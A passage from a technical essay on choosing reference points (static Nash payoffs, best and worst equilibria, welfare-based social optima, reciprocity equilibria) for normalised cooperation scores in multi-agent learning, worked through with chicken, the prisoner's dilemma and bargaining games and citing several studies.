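| **Mixed equilibrium** | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Minmax payoffs** | 2 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

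Two studies could both calculate correctly and still disagree, with one reporting that the second pair cooperates less than selfish players would and the other reporting some cooperation by the same pair.

Each candidate has some claim to be the low reference. The pure equilibria are stable, but they give two identical drivers different payoffs, and the rules don't determine who yields. They also spoil the individual scores, because the driver who earns 4 would lose a point by moving to the social optimum, which makes that driver's denominator negative. The mixed equilibrium gives both drivers the same expected payoff, but they crash in a quarter of all rounds. The minmax payoffs are unique and easy to calculate, but no equilibrium of the stage game gives both drivers so little.

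In the repeated game, patient drivers can sustain mutual yielding too. If a driver who breaks the agreement has to yield in every later round, the agreement holds when the discount factor is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3. If both drivers switch to the mixed equilibrium instead, the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2.

### A known final round

With a known final round, constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so "above Nash" has one meaning again.

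Chicken does not become simple in the same way, because it has several stage-game equilibria, which players can use to reward and punish each other even near the end. In a three-round game without discounting, for example, both drivers can yield in round 1, A alone in round 2 and B alone in round 3. Each then earns 3, 1 and 4 in some order, for a total of 8. If A drives on in round 1, A earns 4 but then has to yield alone in both remaining rounds, for a total of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. B would lose just as much by driving on. Mutual yielding in round 1 is therefore part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, even though both drivers know when the game ends.

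Uncertainty about the other player can also restore cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in a long but finitely repeated game, a small probability that a player is "irrational" in a suitable way can support any payoffs that the folk theorem allows in the infinitely repeated game. The result depends heavily on which kind of irrationality the players consider possible.

Experimenters often train agents on episodes of fixed length, and the equilibria then depend on whether the agents can tell which round they are in. A policy that takes only the previous round's moves as input cannot recognize the last round. If both agents are limited to such policies, cooperation backed by retaliation can be an equilibrium, because an agent cannot plan to defect only at the end. Giving the agents a round counter removes this equilibrium.

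### The best and worst equilibria

The price of anarchy compares the social optimum with the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability compares it with the best. Apt and Schäfer (2011) give examples of both in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*.

The two prices are the same if all equilibria are equally good. In Apt and Schäfer's public goods game, each of *n* players has an amount *b* and decides how much of it to contribute. A central authority multiplies the contributions by *c* and divides the result evenly. Each contributed point returns *c*/*n* to the person who gave it. When *n* is larger than *c*, this is less than 1, so in equilibrium nobody contributes and each player keeps *b*. At the social optimum everyone contributes everything and ends up with *cb*, so both prices are *c*.

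In a game where players share the cost of the facilities they use, the price of anarchy can be much higher than the price of stability. Apt and Schäfer cite a result that puts the price of anarchy at *n* and the price of stability at 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*n*. With ten players, the worst equilibrium can cost 10 times as much as the optimum, and the best at most about 2.9 times as much.

Repetition can separate the prices even in a game where they start out equal:

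| | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma, one round** | 2 | 2 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, repeated, patient players** | 2 | 1 |
| **Chicken, one round** | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| **Chicken, repeated, patient players** | up to 3 | 1 |

The last row shows that repetition can also make things worse. Suppose the drivers crash for three rounds, both yield for two, and then repeat the pattern. A driver who departs from it has to yield in every later round, for a payoff of 1 a round. The pattern averages 1.2 a round for each driver in the long run, so with a discount factor of 0.95 both prefer to follow it. Their joint payoff of 2.4 is well below that of every stage-game equilibrium. With a pure equilibrium as the low end, the drivers score −2.6, even though neither could gain by changing its policy.

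Agents can therefore score below 0 while playing an equilibrium, or above 0 while acting only in their own interest.

### Which policies can the players use?

The set of equilibria also depends on the policies the researcher allows. If policies cannot respond to earlier moves, each player repeats the same action, or the same random mix of actions, in every round. The only equilibria are then those of the stage game, however patient the players are. Letting policies depend on just the previous round is enough to allow tit-for-tat and make cooperation possible in equilibrium.

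A Markov policy depends only on the current state of the game, such as the number of fish left in a fishing game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, nothing carries over from one round to the next, so a Markov policy ignores the past. But if the researcher counts the last round's moves as part of the state, tit-for-tat becomes a Markov policy. A study that uses a Markov equilibrium as its low reference should therefore specify what the state includes, because that determines whether players can retaliate.

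Finite memory by itself excludes very little. A finite automaton is a rule with a limited number of internal states. Grim trigger, for example, needs only two, one for cooperating and one for punishing. Burkov and Chaib-draa cite a theorem by Kalai and Stanford that for any subgame-perfect equilibrium and any margin of error, some finite automaton yields nearly the same payoffs, and no player can gain more than the margin by deviating from it, though the automaton may need many states.

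The minmax payoff also depends on whether players can randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, where the winner earns 1 and the loser −1, a player who must punish with a fixed action can be beaten every time, so the opponent's minmax payoff is 1. If the punisher can play all three actions with equal probability, it falls to 0. Fudenberg and Maskin observe that minmax payoffs are often lower with randomisation, which allows harsher threats and a larger set of equilibria.

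Players may also coordinate through a shared signal. If the drivers in chicken both see the same coin toss, they can use it to decide who yields. Their joint payoff is still 5, but each now expects 2.5. A mediator who sends private recommendations can raise the joint payoff. Suppose the mediator picks with equal probability among "both yield", "only A yields" and "only B yields", and tells each driver only their own part. A driver told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or to drive on, and so expects 2 from either action. A driver told to drive on knows that the other will yield. Neither gains by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium. Its joint payoff is 16/3, or about 5.33, more than in any Nash equilibrium of the single round. If 16/3 were the low reference, the pair with a joint payoff of 5 would score −0.5.

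Burkov and Chaib-draa point out that, in practice, private recommendations require a reliable mediator before every round, or a round of communication that takes the mediator's place. A public random signal is a weaker assumption because all players only need to observe it at certain points in the game.

### Computing the equilibria

Researchers can calculate equilibria of small repeated games. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) gives an algorithm for two players who care about their long-run average payoff. Its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game. At the time, nobody knew whether such an algorithm existed for a single round. The repeated game turned out to be easier because the folk theorem shows how to build an equilibrium out of threats.

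The algorithm first calculates each player's minmax payoff. It then picks a feasible target that gives both players at least that much and finds a cycle of moves that averages to the target. Finally, it adds a punishment phase for each player, just long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, after which the cycle resumes. In chicken, the target could be 3 points each. A driver who deviates gains 1 extra point. If the other then drives on for one round, the deviator earns at most 1 instead of 3, so one round of punishment is enough. The resulting strategy resembles tit-for-tat and needs only a few internal states.

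The method produces an equilibrium for whichever target the user chooses, so it doesn't determine which equilibrium should mark the low end. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012) extends it to two-player games with changing states and searches for the "egalitarian point", the fairest Pareto-efficient outcome. This point is more useful as a high reference than as a low one.

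Long-run averages give no weight to any finite number of rounds. With discounting, the algorithm has to check whether the future is valuable enough to deter each deviation. Burkov and Chaib-draa's method starts from the fact that an equilibrium payoff *v* combines this round's payoff *r* with a promised future payoff *w*:

*v* = (1 − *δ*)*r* + *δw*.

For each player, *v* must be at least (1 − *δ*)*d* + *δm*, where *d* is the most the player could earn this round by deviating and *m* is the player's worst equilibrium payoff, which serves as the punishment. The promise *w* must also be an equilibrium payoff. The definition is circular, so the method narrows the set of possible payoffs step by step.

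With two players, the algorithm starts with one large square that contains every possible pair of payoffs. It tests whether each square contains a pair that some combination of moves and promises can support, using only promises from squares that remain, and removes the squares that fail. When all remaining squares pass, it cuts each into four and tests again, until the squares are small enough for the required accuracy. The remaining squares become the internal states of a policy that the players can follow.

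In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the surviving area shrinks to mutual defection when the discount factor is near 0 and grows towards the full folk-theorem area when the factor is large. Burkov and Chaib-draa also tested a market with two firms, each of which chooses low, medium or high output. Each firm earns 10 if both choose low output and 7 if both choose medium output, which is the only stage-game equilibrium. A firm that deviates from mutual low output earns 15. If the firms punish deviation by returning to the stage-game equilibrium, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least (15 − 10)/(15 − 7) = 0.625. Harsher punishments can sustain cooperation above 4/7 (about 0.571). At a discount factor of 0.6, the method kept both the cooperative payoff of 10 and a punishment payoff of 0 in the equilibrium set.

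The static Nash payoff in this market is thus 7 points above the lowest equilibrium payoff. Two firms that average 8.5 score 0.5 when measured from the static Nash payoff and 0.85 when measured from the lowest equilibrium payoff.

Greater accuracy takes much more computing time. For a simple two-player coordination game, the calculation took 15 seconds at a tolerance of 0.5 and 1,750 seconds at 0.025. With more than two players, randomised policies make each test a much harder optimisation problem. Only the version that assumes a public signal is guaranteed to keep every subgame-perfect payoff when players can randomise.

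### Which equilibria can agents learn?

A low reference point is more informative if self-interested learners might end up there. This is doubtful for many mixed equilibria. In chicken, both drivers would have to yield with probability exactly 1/2, even though each is indifferent between yielding and driving on.

So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, asked which mixed equilibria simple learners can reach. The learners know their own payoffs but not the other players'. Each round, they take a small step towards a smoothed best reply, which favours better actions without putting all the probability on the best one.

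So and Ma's test uses a matrix that records how each player's incentives change when another player's probabilities change. A small disturbance grows if any eigenvalue of this matrix has a positive real part, dies out if all real parts are negative, and can circle around the equilibrium if the eigenvalues are purely imaginary. A player's own probabilities do not affect its incentives, so the diagonal blocks are zero and the eigenvalues add up to zero. If one eigenvalue has a negative real part, another must have a positive one, so a mixed equilibrium can pass the test only if all eigenvalues are purely imaginary. So and Ma call the equilibrium uniformly stable if the eigenvalues stay purely imaginary whatever positive weights the players' learning rules put on their incentives.

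The mixed equilibrium in chicken is unstable. If B yields with probability *y*, A earns (1 + 2*y*) − 4*y* = 1 − 2*y* more by yielding than by driving on. This advantage falls by 2 per unit of *y*, and the same holds for B. The matrix of these slopes has zeros on the diagonal and −2 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 2 and −2, and the positive eigenvalue means that some small deviations grow. If B becomes slightly less likely to yield, A has a reason to yield more often, which gives B a reason to yield even less, and they drift towards a pure equilibrium.

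If an equilibrium and all strategies near it pass the test, learners that start close enough and take small enough steps approach it, and their error after *t* rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t*. So and Ma also proved that in this case no small joint change in strategies could make every player better off, when each player's payoff excludes the parts that player cannot influence. If the equilibrium itself fails the test, at least some smoothed best-reply rules never settle there, however small their steps. So and Ma believe this is true of almost all such rules but have not proved it.

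The main convergence theorem applies only to games with one equilibrium, and the learners adapt to current behaviour without trying to influence what others do later. Agents whose policies respond to past moves play a different game, with other equilibria.

The collective benefit also applies only to mixed equilibria. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a strict equilibrium, meaning that each player would lose by switching alone, and learners can settle there even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Learnability is therefore a reason to drop the mixed equilibrium of chicken as a low reference, but not a reason to drop chicken's pure equilibria or mutual defection.

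### The case for the static Nash payoff

The best argument for the static Nash payoff is that anyone with the payoff table can calculate it and get the same number. It doesn't depend on the discount factor, the length of memory or the accuracy of an algorithm. It is also an equilibrium payoff of the repeated game, because if all players repeat a stage-game equilibrium regardless of history, no player can ever gain by deviating.

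Using the static Nash payoff as the low end also has some empirical support. Tewolde and colleagues note that, in earlier work on multi-agent learning, agents that learn independently in one-round social dilemmas tend to end up defecting. In these games, the static Nash payoff is a fair estimate of what agents earn when they optimise separately and ignore how their behaviour affects others. A score above 0 then means that the agents earn more than they would if each ignored the past and looked after itself.

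The estimate is less reliable elsewhere. The pricing algorithms that Eschenbaum and colleagues trained also learned independently, but they earned profits above the static Nash level. Chicken has several static Nash payoffs, and learning is unlikely to produce the mixed one. In the market with two firms, the static payoff is far above the worst equilibrium, and patient players can earn more than the static payoff while acting in their own interest.

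These objections apply more to the conclusions researchers draw from the reference than to its use. If the stage game has a single equilibrium, its payoff is the best default, provided that the study describes higher payoffs as "above the static Nash payoff" and not as a departure from equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the study should report the score against each one that learners could plausibly reach, and give the minmax payoffs as a floor. If the agents did better than some of these equilibria but not others, that is a finding about the game, and averaging the scores would hide it.

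## Which social optimum should mark the high end?

Which outcome is the social optimum depends on how one player's points are weighed against another's. So far, the players' points have been added up. A different welfare measure can make another outcome of the same game the optimum, and so can a change in the policies that the players may use.

### Three welfare measures

Economists call the sum of payoffs utilitarian welfare and the payoff of the worst-off player egalitarian welfare. The Nash product comes from John Nash's work on bargaining. It multiplies the players' gains over a disagreement point, which is what each of them gets if they fail to cooperate. With payoffs *u* and disagreement payoffs *d*, the product for two players is

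(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).

The Nash product makes sense only for outcomes that give each player at least the disagreement payoff, because two losses would also multiply to a positive number.

In the running prisoner's dilemma, the natural disagreement point is mutual defection, with 1 point each. Mutual cooperation then has a Nash product of 1 × 1 = 1, and no other outcome or mixture of outcomes has a higher one. Mutual cooperation is also best by the other two measures, so the choice of measure doesn't affect the ceiling. It does affect the scores of the pairs that average 1.6:

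| | Payoffs | Score by sum | Score by worst-off player | Score by Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate at random 60% of the time** | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| **One exploits the other** | 0.4, 2.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 | not defined |

The 0.36 looks low because it is the product of two gains of 0.6. Its square root is 0.6. A study that uses a Nash product in the normalised score should take this root (the *n*th root with *n* players). Otherwise, its scores will look lower than those of a study that uses the sum.

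All three measures count only the players, so two firms that raise prices together can reach the optimum at their customers' expense.

### What happens when one player's units change

Suppose a game has two outcomes, one worth 3 points to A and 1 to B, and the other worth 1 to A and 2 to B. Tripling B's payoffs would not change either player's incentives, because B would still prefer the same outcomes to the same degree.

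| | Original (3, 1) | Original (1, 2) | B tripled (3, 3) | B tripled (1, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| **Worst-off player** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Nash product, measured from (0, 0)** | 3 | 2 | 9 | 6 |

Tripling A's payoffs changes how the two outcomes compare. The first outcome had the higher sum and now has the lower one. The outcomes were tied on the worst-off player's payoff, but now one is clearly better. The Nash product triples for both outcomes, so their order stays the same, and the factor of 3 cancels in a normalised score. Two agents that always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma therefore still score 1 with the Nash product after A's payoffs are tripled, but only 0.8 with the sum.

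The Nash product, however, depends on a correct disagreement point. If A gets 2 extra points in both original outcomes, they become (5, 1) and (3, 2). The disagreement point should then move from (0, 0) to (2, 0), which keeps the products at 3 and 2. If it stays at (0, 0), the products are 5 and 6 and the order flips. Moving the point is easy when everyone agrees where it was, but in chicken the candidates are the same equilibria that were considered for the low end of the scale. If the drivers' disagreement point is the equilibrium in which A drives on and B yields, no outcome is better for both of them, so the "optimum" is the disagreement point itself.

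Whether insensitivity to units is an advantage depends on what the payoffs measure. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) note that this insensitivity is usually justified by assuming that one person's utility can't be compared with another's, whereas the sum assumes that it can. If the payoffs are tonnes of fish or euros, they can be compared across players, and their sum has a plain meaning. If the experimenter made up the payoffs, the exchange rate between the players is made up too, so a ranking that depends on it is weak evidence.

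### When taking turns beats steady cooperation

Mutual cooperation may not be the social optimum even when the optimum is measured by the sum of the players' payoffs. If the temptation payoff in the running example rises from 3 to 5 and the others stay the same, the payoffs are *T* = 5, *R* = 2, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0. The order *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* still holds, but the players now earn 4 points jointly when both cooperate and 5 when one exploits the other. Two players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 points each per round.

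| | Joint payoff | Score if mutual cooperation is the ceiling | Score if taking turns is the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutual defection** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mutual cooperation** | 4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| **Taking turns** | 5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| **A exploits B in every round** | 5 | 1.5 | 1 |

A researcher who assumes that mutual cooperation is the social optimum would give a perfect score to agents that miss a third of the available gain. This could easily happen. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), two selfish learners typically settled on mutual cooperation in a game where taking turns pays more. When one of them used a learning rule that also took fairness into account, more than 99 per cent of runs ended with the players taking turns.

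Agents that use other learning rules can also learn to alternate. *How individuals learn to take turns* simulates two versions of the prisoner's dilemma, both with payoffs of 0 for mutual cooperation, −200 for mutual defection and −300 for being exploited. With a temptation payoff of 100, taking turns would average −100, and the agents learned to cooperate simultaneously. With a payoff of 500, taking turns averages 100, and they learned to alternate. On a scale from mutual defection (−200) to alternation (100), mutual cooperation in the second version scores 0.67, the same as in our example.

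Many researchers avoid the problem by requiring 2*R* > *T* + *S*, as *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) does. If nobody has checked the equivalent condition in a larger environment, researchers notice that a ceiling is too low only when agents exceed it, as they did in Pant and Yu's *Coopetition-Gym v1*.

The last row of the table shows that permanent exploitation has the same total payoff as taking turns, so only a measure that is sensitive to distribution can separate them. One such measure is the worst-off player's average payoff, which is 2.5 points when the players alternate and 0 when A always exploits B. This requires averaging each player's payoffs over the whole game before taking the lower one. A researcher who instead takes the lower payoff in each round and then averages gets 0 in both cases, and would conclude that mutual cooperation,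 with 2, is best. The order of these two steps doesn't affect the sum, so it is easy to overlook when switching to another measure.

### Three ceilings for three questions

In the game with payoffs 5, 2, 1 and 0, there are at least three totals that someone might reasonably call the best possible.

The unconstrained optimum is 5, the most the players could earn if one person controlled them all. The difference between this and what they actually earn is the value lost, whatever the reason.

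The best equilibrium gives the most that self-interested players could have obtained, which depends on how patient they are. Suppose they take turns defecting and defect forever if anyone departs from the pattern. The player whose turn it is to cooperate earns 0 now, 5 in the next round, 0 in the one after, and so on, for a discounted average of 5*δ*/(1 + *δ*). Defecting instead earns 1 in every round. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if 5*δ*/(1 + *δ*) ≥ 1, or *δ* ≥ 1/4.

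If *δ* is below 1/4, neither player cooperates in any equilibrium. Defecting always gains a player at least 1 point in the current round. Since the other player must receive at least the minmax payoff of 1, a cooperator can expect at most 4 of the 5 joint points per round in the future, which is 3 more than under permanent defection. Cooperation therefore requires 1 × (1 − *δ*) ≤ 3*δ*, which again gives a threshold of 1/4. The highest joint payoff in equilibrium is 5 when *δ* is at least 1/4 and 2 when it is lower.

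The best constant action, which both players repeat in every round, is worth 4. This value shows how well a simple rule does, which helps in judging whether complicated learned policies were worth the trouble. Even with permanent defection as the punishment, the harshest available, mutual cooperation in every round is an equilibrium only if the discount factor is at least (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 3/4. For discount factors between 1/4 and 3/4, taking turns is an equilibrium but steady cooperation is not.

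Two agents that always defect, with a discount factor of 0.2, fall 3 points short of the social optimum and 2 points short of the best constant action, but no equilibrium would give them more. Learning to pursue their own interests better would not have helped, because neither has an incentive to cooperate. With a discount factor of 0.8, the same behaviour also falls 3 points short of the best equilibrium, so the agents could have sustained a better outcome.

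Reporting both the social optimum and the best Nash equilibrium splits the loss into two parts. In a single round of chicken, the optimum has a joint payoff of 6 and the best equilibrium has 5. If two drivers get 4.5, they lose 1 point because the optimum is not an equilibrium and another 0.5 because they did not reach the best equilibrium.

Some authors use "social optimum" for both the best outcome overall and the best equilibrium. Nguyen, White and Nguyen (2023), in *Social Optimum Equilibrium Selection for Distributed Multi-Agent Optimization*, define it as a stable state with the highest total payoff, and state that one always exists. In their small example, two users of a wireless network choose between two resources. The better of the two equilibria, which gives the users 6 and 4 megabits per second, is also the best outcome overall. The two meanings differ in a one-round prisoner's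 dilemma, where mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Nguyen and colleagues guarantee that a social optimum exists by having each agent optimise the group's total instead of its own payoff. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but only because it changes the payoffs and therefore the game. Researchers often use the same substitution to estimate the highest possible total payoff in games that are too large to solve.

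Kiremitci and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks*, distinguish the highest welfare at any equilibrium from the highest welfare overall. They generated random payoffs between 0 and 1 for a game with seven agents and three actions each, which gives 2,187 combinations of actions. Three of these were pure equilibria, each with a different level of welfare. The combination with the highest welfare was not an equilibrium.

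They measure performance by regret, which is the welfare of the best equilibrium multiplied by the number of rounds, minus the welfare the agents achieved. The definition of equilibrium includes a tolerance, the gain from deviating that an agent is willing to forgo. When the tolerance is near zero, the target is the best equilibrium in the ordinary sense, but when it is unlimited, every combination of choices qualifies and the target becomes the unconstrained optimum. The two ceilings are therefore the ends of one scale, which measures how much agents will give up for the group.

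The agents in this study don't know the game and see only their own payoffs. In each phase they try a combination of actions. An agent whose action is close enough to a best reply may announce that it is content, with a probability that rises with its payoff. The agents randomise independently, so the probability that all seven announce they are content is the product of their individual probabilities. The rule makes this product largest at the equilibrium with the highest welfare. Each agent finally commits to the action it played most often when all seven were content.

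Kiremitci and Sayin ran the method with the sum and with the product of payoffs as the welfare measure. For each measure, they targeted first the best equilibrium and then the optimum. Average welfare over 50 runs approached the target in all four cases, but more slowly when the target was an equilibrium. Agents that follow the procedure can therefore find either target, but self-interested agents may not follow it, since an agent that announced contentment only at its favourite equilibrium could steer the others there.

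Their optimum is also a single combination of actions. This restriction doesn't lower the maximum sum, because no alternation can average more than the best combination repeated in every round, but it can lower the maximum product. In the game with payoffs 5, 2, 1 and 0, measured from zero, the best single outcome is mutual cooperation, with a product of 2 × 2 = 4, while taking turns gives each player an average of 2.5 and a product of 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25.

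### How much the measure matters among equilibria

If there are several equilibria, the best one also depends on the welfare measure. In *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, Shedlezki and Agmon (2026) compared four measures in a route-planning game. Two travellers on a network each want to reach their own destination as early as possible. Certain junctions delay a lone traveller more than they delay a pair, so travellers can arrive sooner by meeting and travelling together for a while. Each traveller chooses a complete route in advance.

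Shedlezki and Agmon prove that the game always has a pure equilibrium, but another outcome may be better for both travellers. In one of their examples, two travellers take a detour between two junctions because one would leave the other halfway along the direct route. Both would arrive earlier if they could commit to the direct route. The optimum here is the shortest total travel time. Shedlezki and Agmon find it by searching for the best places to meet and part, with the fastest shared route in between.

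They then calculated the prices of anarchy and stability relative to this minimum. The price of anarchy rose sharply when more than half of the junctions rewarded cooperation. The gap between the equilibria and the optimum also widened as each joint passage saved more time, because unstable plans could then save more. The equilibria came close to the optimum on longer routes.

The average number of equilibria rose from 1.02 when a tenth of the junctions rewarded cooperation to 2.58 when all of them did. The travellers can agree to pick an equilibrium by lottery, and Shedlezki and Agmon chose the odds with four bargaining solutions. The utilitarian solution maximises the total time saved compared with travelling alone, and the egalitarian solution maximises the smaller of the two savings. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two savings. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each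 traveller the same share of the most they could have saved.

The choice made little difference to travel time. In cases with more than one equilibrium and with 70 per cent of the junctions rewarding cooperation, the average travel time at the optimum was 38.9 per cent of the time needed alone. It was 39.4 per cent with the utilitarian and Nash solutions and 40.2 per cent with the other two. Both stability and fairness therefore added little travel time in this game, probably because travellers who share a stretch of road avoid the same delays at the same junctions, so they have little to disagree about.

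### Agents that cooperate by different measures

Stastny and colleagues study games in which the choice of measure matters a great deal. Their simplest example is a version of "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two players, A and B, want to attend a concert together but prefer different ones. If both choose Bach, A gets 4 and B gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

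| | Payoffs | Sum | Worst-off player | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both choose Bach** | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| **Both choose Stravinsky** | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| **Shared coin toss decides** | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |
| **Different concerts** | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the first three rows is the optimum by one measure. The coin toss is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, since it gives each player three quarters of their maximum payoff. All three are equilibria (the coin toss is a correlated equilibrium, which needs the shared coin), so distinguishing the optimum from the best equilibrium doesn't determine which of them should mark the high end.

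Suppose that two companies train agents separately, one to maximise the sum of payoffs and the other to protect the worst-off player. Each agent cooperates perfectly with a copy of itself. When the two agents meet, one goes to Bach and the other to Stravinsky in every round, so both earn nothing. Neither agent is selfish, and if A's agent is the egalitarian one, it keeps choosing the concert that A likes less. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

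The argument has limits, which its proponents largely acknowledge. Some outcomes are indefensible by any impartial measure. For example, only partiality towards the second player could justify choosing (1, 11) over (15, 10). In symmetric games, where the players could swap places without changing anything, a fair coin toss is optimal by every impartial measure. The prisoner's dilemma is simpler still, as long as mutual cooperation gives higher average payoffs than taking turns defecting. The difficulty therefore arises only in asymmetric games with several efficient equilibria.

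Part of the disagreement in the example also comes from the units. If we double B's payoffs, the two concerts are worth (4, 2) and (2, 4), and the coin toss is optimal by all three measures. People who agree on how much B's points are worth may therefore disagree less than the original table suggests.

To test the argument, Stastny and colleagues trained agents in two ordinary social dilemmas and two asymmetric bargaining games. One of their methods extends the algorithm in Lerer and Peysakhovich's *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017). That algorithm learns a cooperative policy and a punishing one. It estimates how much the partner gains by departing from the cooperative policy, and when the total passes a threshold, it punishes for long enough to cancel the gain. Lerer and Peysakhovich defined cooperation as maximising the sum of the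 players' payoffs, which they considered natural for their symmetric games. They added that other settings may call for a different objective, and that players who can divide the gains in several ways also have a coordination problem.

Stastny and colleagues let the user choose the welfare measure. In the ordinary dilemmas, agents from separate training runs generally cooperated. In the bargaining games, performance fell slightly when both agents used the same measure and heavily when one used the sum of payoffs and the other a measure that penalises inequality. The second bargaining game showed how disagreement over the measure can lead to conflict. Two agents move around a grid and collect coins, some of which they can only take together. Taking the joint coins every time maximises the sum but benefits one player more, so an agent using the measure that penalises inequality sometimes takes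 a coin for itself to reduce the gap. The other agent classified some of these moves as defection and punished them.

Agents can disagree even without an explicit welfare measure. Another method, LOLA, trains each agent to account for how its behaviour affects the other's learning. In the concert game, separate LOLA runs settled on different efficient outcomes, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate with each other.

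### Agreeing on a measure or reporting several

If the developers agreed on a welfare measure before training, this would remove most of the loss in these experiments, though not the slight fall that occurred when both agents used the same measure. But the developers would have to bargain over which measure to use, because each one favours someone. In the concert game, A's developer has a reason to prefer the sum, and B's developer has a reason to prefer the egalitarian measure.

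Formal properties don't settle the choice either. According to Stastny and colleagues' overview, the sum and the egalitarian measure depend on the players' units. The Nash product does not, but maximizing either it or the sum can leave a player worse off after payoffs have risen. For example, if Bach were worth only 2.5 to A, Stravinsky would have the higher sum, 4 against 3.5. Raising A's payoff from Bach to 4 would give Bach the higher sum, and B would lose a point even though no payoff in the table fell. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution avoids both problems, but its choice among the other options can depend on an option that nobody chooses.

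Another approach is to make the agents flexible. Stastny and colleagues gave their algorithm a set of acceptable measures. If the partner appears to be following a different measure, the agent picks again from its own set, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. Coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets had nothing in common. However, an inflexible partner can exploit this, because an agent that accepts two measures will end up following whichever one the partner insists on. Every developer therefore has some incentive to build inflexible agents.

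A researcher who only wants to evaluate agents can report several measures instead of choosing one. Stastny and colleagues calculate a normalised score for each measure, with the payoffs of failed coordination as the low end, and keep the highest. If we apply this to the concert game with the sum and the egalitarian measure, players who both choose Bach score 5/5 = 1 by the sum, players who both choose Stravinsky score 2/2 = 1 by the worst-off player's payoff, and players who choose different concerts score 0. Taking the maximum suits their purpose, which was to detect failures that nobody could defend.

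As a general measure of cooperation it is lenient, because adding another welfare measure to the list can raise a score but never lower it. The separate scores contain more information. Choosing Bach scores 1 by the sum and 0.5 by the worst-off player, Stravinsky scores 0.8 and 1, and the coin toss scores 0.9 and 0.75. Readers can see that moving from Stravinsky to Bach raises the first score by 0.2 and lowers the second by 0.5, and can judge that trade-off by how much they care about the total and about equality.

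## What is a reciprocity equilibrium, and where does it lie between the other two?

Some researchers use a reciprocity equilibrium as a third reference point beside the static Nash payoff and the social optimum, but the term has at least three meanings. Game theorists usually mean an ordinary equilibrium of the repeated game, in which selfish players follow conditional policies. Behavioural economists mean an equilibrium among players who care about kindness as well as their own payoffs. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu) adds a term for reciprocity to each player's utility. In the running prisoner's dilemma example, these equilibria can lie at opposite ends of the scale from the Nash payoff to the social optimum.

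### Selfish players with conditional policies

In the running example, a player who cooperates loses 1 point. Against a tit-for-tat partner, the player also gains 2 points in the next round, because the partner copies the move. Those 2 points are worth 2*δ* now, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 2*δ* ≥ 1, or *δ* ≥ 1/2. This comparison is the same in every round, whatever happened before. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in Nash equilibrium whenever *δ* ≥ 1/2, because neither can gain from any deviation, whether defecting once, in every other round or forever.

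The comparison also explains why tit-for-tat was not subgame-perfect at a discount factor of *δ* = 0.8. When *δ* is above 1/2, cooperating is better than retaliating, even right after the partner has defected. When *δ* is below 1/2, retaliating is worthwhile, but cooperating in the first round is not. Tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect only when *δ* is exactly 1/2, because cooperating and defecting are then equally good.

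A more forgiving policy can pass the test at higher discount factors. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after cooperation, and after a defection it cooperates with probability *q*. Cooperating now therefore raises the partner's probability of cooperating in the next round by 1 − *q*, which returns 1.6(1 − *q*) points at a discount factor of *δ* = 0.8. At *q* = 3/8, this equals the 1 point the player gives up by cooperating. Every move is then equally good after every history, so retaliating is a best reply and the equilibrium is subgame-perfect. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, give the general limit. If a player who cooperates gives up *c* and the partner receives *b*, full cooperation is a Nash equilibrium as long as *q* is at most 1 − *c*/(*bδ*).

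Noise makes the difference between the two kinds of equilibrium more important, because players have to carry out their threats after accidental defections. Suppose again that each player picks a move by coin toss in one round out of ten. With a discount factor of 0.8, tit-for-tat is no longer even a Nash equilibrium, because a player gains by forgiving the accidents. Generous tit-for-tat is an equilibrium only if it forgives about 31 per cent of defections, and the players then average about 1.87 points in the long run. A researcher who tests agents under this noise should use 1.87, not 2, as the equilibrium payoff.

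Without noise, tit-for-tat's weakness does not lower the reference point, because grim trigger sustains the same 2 points a round in a subgame-perfect equilibrium from the same threshold. In this game, the best equilibrium with conditional policies therefore always coincides with one of the other two reference points. It adds only information about whether the players are patient enough to sustain cooperation.

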